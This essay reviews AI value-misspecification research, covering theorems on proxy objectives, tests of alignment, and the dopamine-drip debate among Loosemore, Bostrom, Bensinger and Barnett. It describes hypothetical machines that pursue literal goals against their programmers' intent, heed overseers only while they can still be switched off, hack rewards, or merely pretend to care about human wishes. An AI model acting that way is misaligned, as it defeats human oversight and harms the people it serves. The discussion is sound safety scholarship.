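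One commenter in 2009 had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same differences. He expected that a future based on a combination of everyone's values might still horrify him, though less than a galaxy of paperclips would. Yudkowsky predicted that the horror would soon pass. If so, a good future need not match anyone's present values closely, as long as people would come to approve of it. Similarly, MIRI hoped in 2013 that if two projects each built a machine that worked out what people would want on fuller reflection, the results would be about equally good, even if one team was 20 per cent kinder.

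Defenders of fragility can reply that ordinary disagreement is another typical case, since other people have always stopped anyone from remaking the whole world to suit their own values. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the fragility argument to differences between people. If slight differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimisation, you should expect little good from a future optimised by your neighbour. The argument then also gives reason to worry about people with that much power, unless you find this conclusion absurd, which would be a reason to doubt the small-error claim.

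Even if only a narrow range of futures is any good, people might still reach one by aiming for it. The research organisation Forethought takes roughly this view. Its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) builds on an earlier essay's argument that few likely futures capture most of the achievable value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best ones. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, for example, but powered flight is common because engineers aimed at it. Those engineers could crash an aircraft and build another, though, whereas Yudkowsky didn't expect the builders of a superintelligence to get a second attempt.

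## Theorems on objectives that leave something out

None of the early debaters had proved when leaving a value out of a goal must end badly. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, put the problem in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org. He imagined a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. It "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", he wrote, and people who care about one of those variables may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp.

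Suppose a driverless taxi's planner has only one goal, a short journey. Hard braking saves seconds, so passenger comfort ends up as low, and fuel use as high, as the car can make them. The goal doesn't mention the taxi's colour either, but repainting saves no time, so the colour stays the same. Whether an omitted variable goes to an extreme, as Russell says it often will, therefore depends on whether changing it helps with the goal.

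### Four attributes and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves theorems about objectives that leave something out. In its model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people value. True utility, *U*, and a cost function, *C*, both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible only if its cost is no greater than zero, and each attribute has a lower bound.

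A robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of these, leaving the others unmentioned. The robot changes the world gradually, always staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes almost nothing else about the robot's route.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they include only these two in the proxy.

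Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being (these numbers are invented). True utility is then 16. If the robot uses up the spare attention first, revenue and quality rise to about 3.7 each and utility reaches 19.5. It then trades diversity and well-being for revenue and quality. At first this helps, and utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the robot continues until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, less than at the start.

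### Why unmentioned attributes fall to the minimum

The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose the robot had settled on a state with diversity above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly would free some attention without changing the proxy, and the robot could then raise the proxy by devoting that attention to revenue, so it would not have settled there.

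Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved only that an indifferent machine takes something when doing so furthers its objective. In this model, the machine takes everything it can, because taking more always furthers its objective.

The theorem relies on a strong assumption, that cost and utility rise with every attribute. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that a casual reader could easily miss how much depends on it. In the model, reducing one attribute always frees resources for the others. In a real school, playing music might also help pupils learn to read, and a head teacher who wanted high reading scores would then keep some music lessons. The theorem covers only the competition that remains once the optimiser has used every way that raising one attribute helps another.

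Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that their first theorem is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad, because an unmentioned attribute might have a tolerable minimum. They needed a second theorem to show when the result is harmful.

### When the damage has no limit

The second theorem depends on a condition called compactness. For every utility level *u*, the set of states that fit within the budget and have utility of at least *u* (ignoring the lower bounds for now) must be compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

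Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For any proxy that leaves something out, any attribute it leaves out, and any level *u*, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to *u* or below, provided that the attribute's lower bound is low enough. Because *u* can be as low as you like, there is no limit to how much true utility can be lost.

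The main part of the proof concerns the tolerable states, meaning the feasible states whose utility is at or above a chosen disaster threshold. If the set of tolerable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot could still reduce an unmentioned attribute a little and increase a mentioned one, provided the lower bound allows it. The new state has a higher proxy score than any tolerable state, so it cannot be tolerable. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the highest tolerable score, and every state it reaches after that is a disaster.

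Neth gives an example in which compactness fails and the proxy does no harm. Two attributes, *x* and *y*, can add up to at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* that the robot gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which people value twice as much. Utility is still rising when the robot has pushed *x* down to −1,000.

For the damage to occur, trades that are worthwhile at first must eventually stop being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the extra utility it provides per unit of extra cost:

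sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Suppose that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, and that the cost of an extra unit of any attribute never approaches zero. Then compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute increases. Falling sensitivity is common. For example, the tenth advertisement on a page probably earns less than the first and takes up at least as much attention.

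### The same proxy from two starting points

Neth's main example shows what the second theorem leaves open. People care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and neither can fall below zero. The constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, true utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty.

In the best feasible state, happiness and beauty are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, leaving a total of 4.25. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. People lose 1.75 if the world started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but gain 0.25 if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, even though the compactness condition holds in both cases.

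What saves people in the second case is that beauty cannot fall any further. The table shows what would happen with other lower bounds.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final state | Total | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | (4.29, −1) | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

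The theorem guarantees that some lower bound is low enough to cause a loss, but not that the real lower bound is that low. Neth therefore considers compactness too weak to explain why proxies fail.

Neth also considers the compactness assumption too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If utility can never fall below zero, the set of states worth at least zero includes every state, even those with beauty at minus a million, so the set has no boundary in that direction. As an example, he replaces *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all the states in the same order, and the robot ends up in the same corner, but compactness fails.

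Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could reply that a theorem about unlimited damage obviously requires a utility function with no lower bound. But people usually want to know whether they will end up worse off than they are now, and that can happen even if utility has a lower bound. A galaxy full of paperclips, for example, may be worth exactly zero, which would still be worse than the present.

### Balance

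Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. The first theorem then implies that the robot's final state is not the best possible. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed supply of resources. A fair bargain would surely give something to at least one party that the proxy leaves out.

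Minimal Balance holds in the happiness and beauty example because the best state contains plenty of beauty. But it holds whether the world starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2), so it does not determine whether the robot will leave people worse off than before.

*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. With no beauty, the best possible total is 4.25. If today's state is (3, 3), with a total of 6, Actual Balance holds and the robot does harm. The condition fails if today's state is (2, 2), because its total is only 4. Changing utility from *x* + *y* to the version between 0 and 1 doesn't affect whether either of Neth's conditions holds.

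Actual Balance is stricter than necessary. In the recommendation example, if diversity alone fell to zero, the other three attributes could still add up to 17.3, which is better than the 16 at the start. The same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance fails for both. But the robot leaves people worse off because it pushes both attributes to zero at once. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their minimum is worse than the starting state.

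Either form of the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the first theorem already shows where the unmentioned attributes end up. The condition is still useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom implies that Actual Balance holds for novelty, because he thinks no amount of other good things could make up for a future without it. Someone who would happily repeat one perfect day for ever denies this, and no theorem about optimisation can resolve that disagreement.

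All these results concern where the robot ends up, not how soon it gets there. Neth notes that conclusions about speed would require further assumptions about the robot's route. A weak optimiser might stop while the proxy is still beneficial.

### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer remedies, one of which is to make the robot keep the unmentioned attributes as they are. If the world starts at (3, 3) and beauty has to stay at 3, happiness can rise only to about 3.58, for a total of about 6.58, very close to the best possible. Any increase in the proxy is then a real improvement, because nothing else has changed. A NeurIPS referee objected that the real world changes by itself. If the proxy does not mention the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to keep it the same height.

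The other remedy is for people to replace the proxy as the world changes. This cannot work against the worst imaginable robot, which might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The only safe choice would be to switch that robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only when doing so increases the proxy.

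With an efficient robot, people should mention the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. In the recommendation example, revenue and quality start at 2, and an extra unit of either takes much less attention than an extra unit of diversity or well-being, which start at 6. The designers' proxy is therefore right at first. It becomes harmful only after all four attributes reach 5, and by then people should have stopped the robot or changed its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps rising under this method as long as the robot does not change the world too quickly for people to respond. If people instead mention the most and the least sensitive attributes at each step, and the robot holds all the others constant, utility converges to the highest possible level.

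Neth doubts that anyone could do this, because the method requires people to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including the ones they cannot measure. If they knew that much about their true utility, they could give it to the robot directly, as the referee who raised the growing tree example also pointed out. Neth adds that the proof still relies on compactness and so has the same problems as that assumption.

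He prefers a looser version that he calls "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, watch whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stop when it starts to get worse, then look for a better proxy. In his example, if the robot starts at (3, 3) and uses up the spare resources before it trades anything away, people would see the total rise to 6.58 and then begin to fall. If they stopped there, the total would be only 0.06 below the best possible.

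This approach needs much less information, but people still have to know whether things are improving. That can be hard to judge, because some harms take years to appear and a natural disaster could make life worse even while the proxy was doing good. The robot must also let people switch it off. Neth thinks the approach is plausible for public policy. He also thinks it is easier to ensure that an AI system will accept being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every state of the world.

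### A test that allows one mistake

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern attributes missing from the proxy. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what can go wrong when an agent's values pass a demanding test of similarity to human values. In their model, researchers train an agent until it passes the test, then release it to optimise the world with increasing power. As its power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to the states the agent values most.

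They call the agent's value function *η-catastrophic* if average human value ends up no higher than some level *η*, whatever the starting probabilities and the agent's method of optimisation. If human value falls to the lowest level possible in that world, they call the function *catastrophic*. This definition is strict. If an agent ranked a good state and a terrible state equally high, some methods would lead to the good one, so its values would not count as catastrophic.

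Their simplest example is a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and an agent controls two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it prefers the fourth. One optimisation method in the paper multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(*k* × value), where *k* is the agent's power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four settings start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent at *k* = 0, about 70 per cent at *k* = 10 and more than 99 per cent at *k* = 50.

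Suppose the test limits the share of states on which the agent and people disagree. If people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic value function can pass whenever the test allows even one disagreement. With four states, the test would have to keep disagreement below one in four to prevent this, which means allowing none. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so even a test that requires agreement on 99.9999 per cent of them allows one disagreement.

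The threshold is easier to meet if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic agent then has to undervalue all of the perfect states and overvalue the worst state, since otherwise it might choose a perfect one. If human values take at least three levels, the test rules out catastrophe when it allows no more disagreements than there are perfect states.

These thresholds assume that the mistake falls in the worst possible place. If a single mistake instead made the agent favour a random setting over all others, the agent would almost never pick the worst of a million settings. But the switches would still end up in a random position, which would probably cause a crash at a busy junction.

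Cross and colleagues also consider a world with continuous states, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Here the test samples states and requires the agent's values to be close to human values nearly all the time. However strict the test, a catastrophic value function can pass, because it can match human values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike of high value at the state people consider worst. If the spike is narrow enough, the samples will hardly ever land on it, but a powerful optimiser will bring that state about.

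The danger would disappear if the agent's values never differed from human values by more than 0.01 in any state. The state it liked best could then be at most 0.02 worse for people than the best state. But researchers who can check only a sample of states cannot establish that the 0.01 limit holds in the rest.

### Everything on the list, at the wrong price

An objective can also include every attribute but weight some of them wrongly. Cross and colleagues call such an objective a *tradeoff proxy*. It rises with everything people value, but it may trade one thing for another at a rate people would reject. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Even with accurate figures for both, it might buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

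Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when people value some state on the frontier at η or less. For any state on the frontier, including the one people value least, some weighting of the attributes makes the agent rank it highest.

Neth's happiness and beauty example shows how wrong the weights have to be. Suppose the proxy is now *x* + *w* × *y*, where the correct value of *w* is 1.

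| Weight on beauty, *w* | Final state | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 1/4 | (4.00, 2.00) | 6.00 |
| 1/10 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
| 1/19 or less, including 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

If the proxy counts beauty at half its true value, people lose less than 3 per cent of the best total. If it counts beauty at one nineteenth of its true value or less, the result is exactly the same as if it had left beauty out.

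The difference between a small weight and none becomes important when things can get much worse. If beauty could fall as low as −10, maximizing a proxy that left it out would push it all the way down, for a true total of −5.68. If the proxy gave beauty a hundredth of its true weight, beauty would stop falling at about −2.3, for a true total of about 2. Each further unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, until the gain no longer outweighs even the small loss that the proxy counts.

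This protection depends on the gains shrinking in that way. They did not shrink that way for the machine in the previous section, which gave all of society's time to music.

Mentioning every attribute at least guarantees that the agent never wastes anything, because it always ends up on the frontier. A tradeoff proxy could produce the worst possible state only if that state were on the frontier, which requires an oddly shaped set of possibilities. In Neth's example, the worst state is (0, 0), which no tradeoff proxy would choose.

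When its conditions hold, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers every proxy that leaves something out. Cross and colleagues prove only that *some* bad proxies pass their tests. They stress this limit and say the proxy with the narrow spike is not particularly natural. They expect that with a strict test, most proxies likely to arise in practice would match human values well.

To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that training favours simple functions, which might make narrow spikes rare. But a function with a short description in one programming language can have a long one in another, and nobody knows which language best captures the kind of simplicity that real training favours. Meanwhile, Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit how hard an agent optimises,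 such as quantilisers.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences an objective needs to contain. They study objectives that score outcomes rather than scoring actions directly, and define performance as an average over possible environments and human preferences. Their results therefore show more than that a bad proxy exists, but they depend on the probabilities assigned in the model to each environment and set of preferences.

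Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while the second might rearrange the whole world to achieve its goal. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels of performance. Similarly, a coding agent that manages an electricity grid is unlikely to do serious harm by acting at random, because it would need considerable skill even to get a change to the code accepted.

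Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. If the objective is learned from human choices, the data must be at least that large, because the agent cannot learn more about people's preferences than the data contain. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's claim about the size of a safe wish.

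Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and they prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

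## Would an intelligent machine do what we meant? The dopamine drip dispute

Marklund and colleagues measured how much an objective has to contain about what people want. A capable machine could know far more than its objective contains, because it could read what people write and watch how they live. Several critics thought this refuted the early stories, since a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity would surely know that people who ask for happiness don't want to be drugged.

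### The drip and the golem

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) gave the drug story its usual name. The image came from a 2012 *New Yorker* blog post in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. A real drip would give little pleasure, since hardly any dopamine gets from the blood into the brain. Hospitals use it to raise blood pressure. Other versions of the story do not involve a drug. An introductory guide from MIRI describes a machine that rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, because this is easier than building a world that suits them as they are.

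Muehlhauser and Helm worked through many more versions in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). In their thought experiment, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its owner tells it.

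They expected every existing moral theory to produce bad results if a machine followed it. A machine that maximises pleasure would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one experience. Some neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, and a machine that used this definition could alter our brains to add the maximum gloss to lying motionless on the ground. A machine that minimises suffering might painlessly kill everyone. A machine that satisfies desires has reason to change the desires instead of the world, because each person's desires are partly inconsistent and different people's desires conflict, as when two runners want to win the same race. A desire to lie on the ground is one that everyone could satisfy. Hibbard admitted a similar flaw in his own plan that year.

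Muehlhauser and Helm traced these results to the genie's enormous power and its literalness. They defined a literal genie as one that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and ignores common sense. This could describe a machine that fails to grasp what people mean, or one that grasps it perfectly and acts on the exact wording anyway. Much of the later dispute was about which kind of machine the stories described.

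In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom clearly had in mind a machine that understands what its programmers meant. He used the term *perverse instantiation* for cases in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. If the goal is to make us smile, it paralyses our faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the brain region that controls them. If the goal is to make us happy, it implants electrodes in our pleasure centres. Bostrom wrote that the machine may well understand that nobody meant this, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would take their intentions into account only when doing so served that goal, for example while they could still switch it off.

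### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore thought the story contradicted itself. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make everyone happy by keeping them in bottles, yet Muehlhauser called a machine superintelligent for reaching the same conclusion. Hibbard had made much the same complaint about the smiley faces.

Loosemore blamed an assumption about design. He argued that Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Omohundro all had in mind what he called a Canonical Logical AI. This machine stores its knowledge and goals as statements made of symbols, each of which stands for something definite in the world. It chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

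A machine like this would know a lot about its own weaknesses. Its abstract symbols have vague boundaries, its probabilities can be wrong, and new information can overturn its conclusions. Engineers' updates to its reasoning software may have had unexpected effects, and a search that runs out of time can stop at a misleading point. Yet the machine in the story treats its conclusion about the drip as beyond question, which Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He imagined the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go badly wrong and that the drip plan is a perfect example. He wrote that the story makes sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care."

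Loosemore concluded that no coherent machine could both know that it is fallible and act as if it weren't. A Canonical Logical AI would notice the contradiction and rewrite itself as what he called a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. In this design, many simple parts adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. No single goal statement can make the whole system go wrong, because its motives depend on a large amount of context. Loosemore believed that human minds work this way, so he counted about seven billion examples of this design and none of a logical machine with human-level ability.

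In an earlier remark, which Bensinger (2013) quotes in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Loosemore also argued that a machine this confused would never become dangerous. He reasoned that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also fail to understand that a million amps would fry its circuits.

### What a protest is evidence of

Loosemore is right that a sensible machine would never treat its conclusions as certain. But the machine could be wrong about how much pleasure the drip produces, or it could have the wrong goal. The programmers' protests give it excellent evidence that they wrote down the wrong goal, but much less evidence about the drip's effects.

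Suppose the drip would give each person 100 units of pleasure, while ordinary life gives 10 (the numbers are invented). One machine treats the protest as evidence that the drip may not work, in which case the drip would give 0. Another treats it as evidence that its goal may be wrong, and that under the right goal the drip scores −1,000 while ordinary life still scores 10.

| Chance that the programmers are right | Drip's expected score, machine that doubts its facts | Drip's expected score, machine that doubts its goal |
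|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 89 |
| 10% | 90 | −10 |
| 50% | 50 | −450 |
| 95% | 5 | −945 |

The machine that doubts its facts abandons the drip only when the programmers are more than 90 per cent likely to be right, while the one that doubts its goal abandons it at a little over 8 per cent. Both accept that they are fallible, so neither holds Loosemore's doctrine, and the machine that continues the drip is not contradicting itself. It could even agree with the programmers that choosing its goal was a terrible mistake.

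The last column also shows that the kind of machine Loosemore wanted is possible. Russell has since recommended machines that are uncertain about what people want, largely for this reason. But the designers have to make the machine treat a protest as evidence about its goal, and the right goal has to be among the possibilities it considers.

Loosemore also discussed "checking code" that compares the machine's goal with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea in 2011, but then warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anybody before checking. This is a fair question, because Yudkowsky had treated a rule to check first as another quantity to maximise.

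However, a machine can obey such a rule and still defeat its purpose. It might ask for permission to build microscopic medical robots, receive it, and then use the robots on the programmers. To prevent this, somebody would have to think of the consequences the machine must disclose and write them into the rule. A reader of Loosemore's essay on LessWrong made the related point that the published scenarios are only illustrations. Engineers could probably guard against any one of them, but they cannot expect to list every way such a machine might fail.

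Loosemore's prediction that the machine would redesign itself has a similar weakness. A machine whose goal is pleasure would judge a new design by how much pleasure it would produce, so a design that ruled out the drip would score badly. In the conference paper, Loosemore claimed that the machine would "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe", but in the LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

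### Goertzel and Allen on how people would build it

Other critics cared less about logic and more about how engineers would get to such a machine. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and was still one of its advisers when he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The scary idea was that anyone who built advanced AI without something close to a proof of its safety would probably end the human race. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he pieced one together from four claims:

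- A mind picked at random is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
- An AI that reaches a certain level will quite probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- If it started from a design that nobody had proved friendly, this rapid rise will probably end badly for people.

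Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible and doubted the others. He thought human value was robust because it already takes many forms and has changed throughout history. That is weak evidence about the dopamine drip, since people made those changes, not a machine searching for the easiest way to satisfy a definition. His stronger point was that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. The golem genie shows what could happen if someone built a machine with that much power and that little flexibility, but it gives no reason to think anyone will build one.

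He also argued that people grasp their own values mainly through practice and empathy, and much less through explicit statements. He therefore thought the best way to pass values on to a machine would be to interact with it in real life, though he accepted that this was not guaranteed to work. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and only then decide what to do next, which might include a pause. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values without any formal statement of them, as he expected, but mostly from text and human ratings and hardly at all from living alongside people.

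Goertzel's plan depended on there being time between the artificial toddler and the superintelligence. He thought a very fast rise in intelligence was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. The Institute's supporters feared that the experiments themselves might trigger such a rise.

In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Colin Allen (2011) wrote that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, still seemed a long way off. His commentary on Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, mainly criticized its lack of practical guidance. Yudkowsky had warned designers against choosing the wrong goal and against assuming that a system will work in untested situations. Allen did not dispute either warning, but compared them to telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He noted that Yudkowsky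 cited nothing published after 2004, although other researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines.

Allen also argued that the dangers depend on how a machine is developed. A machine that reasons explicitly from stated principles may fail differently from one whose behaviour emerges from many implicit processes, and the descendants of self-driving cars may fail differently from those of military robots. The dopamine drip dispute illustrates this, because the two sides had in mind machines built in different ways.

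### The genie that knows

The year before the paper came out, Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who later worked for MIRI, answered Loosemore's earlier remark. His reply, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, opens with a mock proof. A man wishes for a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finds himself in a heap of ashes. He reasons that this cannot have happened, because a machine too stupid to understand him or too weak to help would not be a superintelligence, and nobody had built it to hate him. He has overlooked the possibility that the machine understood him and didn't care what he meant.

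Bensinger argued that programmers could not make a machine care about their intentions simply by telling it to do what they mean, because they would have to write its goal before they or the machine understood friendliness. The early machine, which he called the seed, would then improve itself. It would eventually understand friendliness better than the programmers did, but it would still be pursuing the goal they had written. They could try adding an instruction to adopt the right values as soon as it was intelligent enough to find them. But they would have to write that instruction in code too, using whatever signs of friendliness they could think of, and those signs would be proxies. Bensinger wrote that if they did find code that made a machine truly care about their intentions, they would have solved the problem of Friendly AI, not avoided it.

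He also doubted that people could teach the seed to understand them in time. The seed might not be sophisticated enough to follow an instruction to start understanding instructions. Working out what human sentences mean might turn out to be thousands of separate problems. Getting a machine to understand "Be friendly" seemed to him at least as hard as programming friendliness directly.

A commenter under the essay argued in nine steps that such a capable AI would very likely not be confused about what it was meant to do. A reply pointed out that the programmers' real preferences, the objectives they state and the code they write can all differ, so a machine may match one without matching the others. Another reader added that existing software that tried to guess what users meant was mostly annoying.

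Bensinger's argument shows that knowledge alone does not create a motive, but not that the motive is hard to build in. To argue that it is hard, he relied on his picture of a seed AI with a goal written in code, separate from everything it learns later. Muehlhauser and Helm had assumed something similar. They had in mind a utility function that assigns values to states of the world. In a footnote, they set aside machines that learn from rewards, because such a machine might seize control of its own reward and never become superintelligent.

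Loosemore's swarm has no such separation. The concept of happiness that the machine improves as it learns about people could also be the one it uses to make plans. The drip is much less likely in this design, since the machine would be aiming at happiness as it now understands it. But Loosemore never showed that the machine would aim at happiness in the first place, and the seven billion humans he gave as examples are not reassuring. MIRI's research agenda, published in 2017, pointed out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. Knowing what they were selected for does not change what they want. However, most people do care about what their parents and friends want, so a mind made of many weak constraints can contain real concern for others if something puts it there.

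### Barnett and MIRI

Language models are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine. They are neural networks whose goals nobody writes as statements, and the same parameters produce both their knowledge and their behaviour. They also learned to discuss human wishes sensibly before they had anything like the power of the machines in the stories, and Bensinger had not expected that order.

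Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people at MIRI should therefore think the problem easier than they once did. He distinguished three things a machine might do: understand human values without revealing what it knows, give people an explicit, readable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, or care about bringing the good outcomes about. He called the second solving the value identification problem. Barnett claimed that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that year, was well on the way to doing this about as well as an ordinary person, but he did not claim that it cared about bringing good outcomes about.

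Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had not thought since 1996 that superintelligences would have trouble modelling reality. In 2024 he gave a longer answer to people who thought language models had refuted his essay on wishes. He imagined that human preferences might take 13,333 bits to specify, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but said that anything from a hundred bits to a billion would pose much the same problem. He wrote that all of this information has to get into whatever steers the machine. A superintelligence would certainly have it among its beliefs, but believing that people want something is different from preferring to give it to them.

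He added that the essay did not even claim that the transfer was difficult, and left open the possibility that people could do it by simply typing in 13,333 answers.

### What the early texts support

The texts support Yudkowsky on whether a superintelligence would understand people. He told Legg in 2008 that a machine able to distinguish smiling faces from happiness would still pursue the faces. Bensinger wrote that the genie should understand your meaning better than you do. The 2017 agenda, citing Bostrom, warned that it is "not sufficient" to build a system intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals. Barnett agrees with all this, and at the top of his post he asks readers not to attribute the opposite view to him.

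Barnett's own claim was that MIRI had treated both specifying the goal and making a machine pursue it as hard problems. Several passages support him. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he listed was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Bensinger's doubts about teaching the seed to understand instructions also support Barnett, as does much of *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky expected a learned category of happiness to go wrong outside its training examples.

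The essay on wishes helps neither side much. Barnett correctly reads it as describing how hard it is to get all of a person's judgements into a wish, but the Outcome Pump has no mind, so the story cannot show what a machine with a mind would find difficult. The 2017 agenda also complicates Barnett's case by comparing values to pictures of cats, which programmers cannot define by a rule but a system can learn to recognise from examples. MIRI had therefore said in print that systems might learn values that programmers could not write down. Barnett himself thinks the complexity of value shows only that machines need to learn values instead of having programmers write them out.

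The clearest point in his favour is about timing. He quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. The colleague accepted this as a reason to change some of their models. A commenter in the 2024 discussion explained why the order matters. A machine must understand what people want before it can care about it, and the old fear was that a machine able to understand this would already be able to kill everyone. If understanding comes earlier, developers can try to train a weak machine to act on it. The commenter stressed that they might instead produce a machine that only pretends to.

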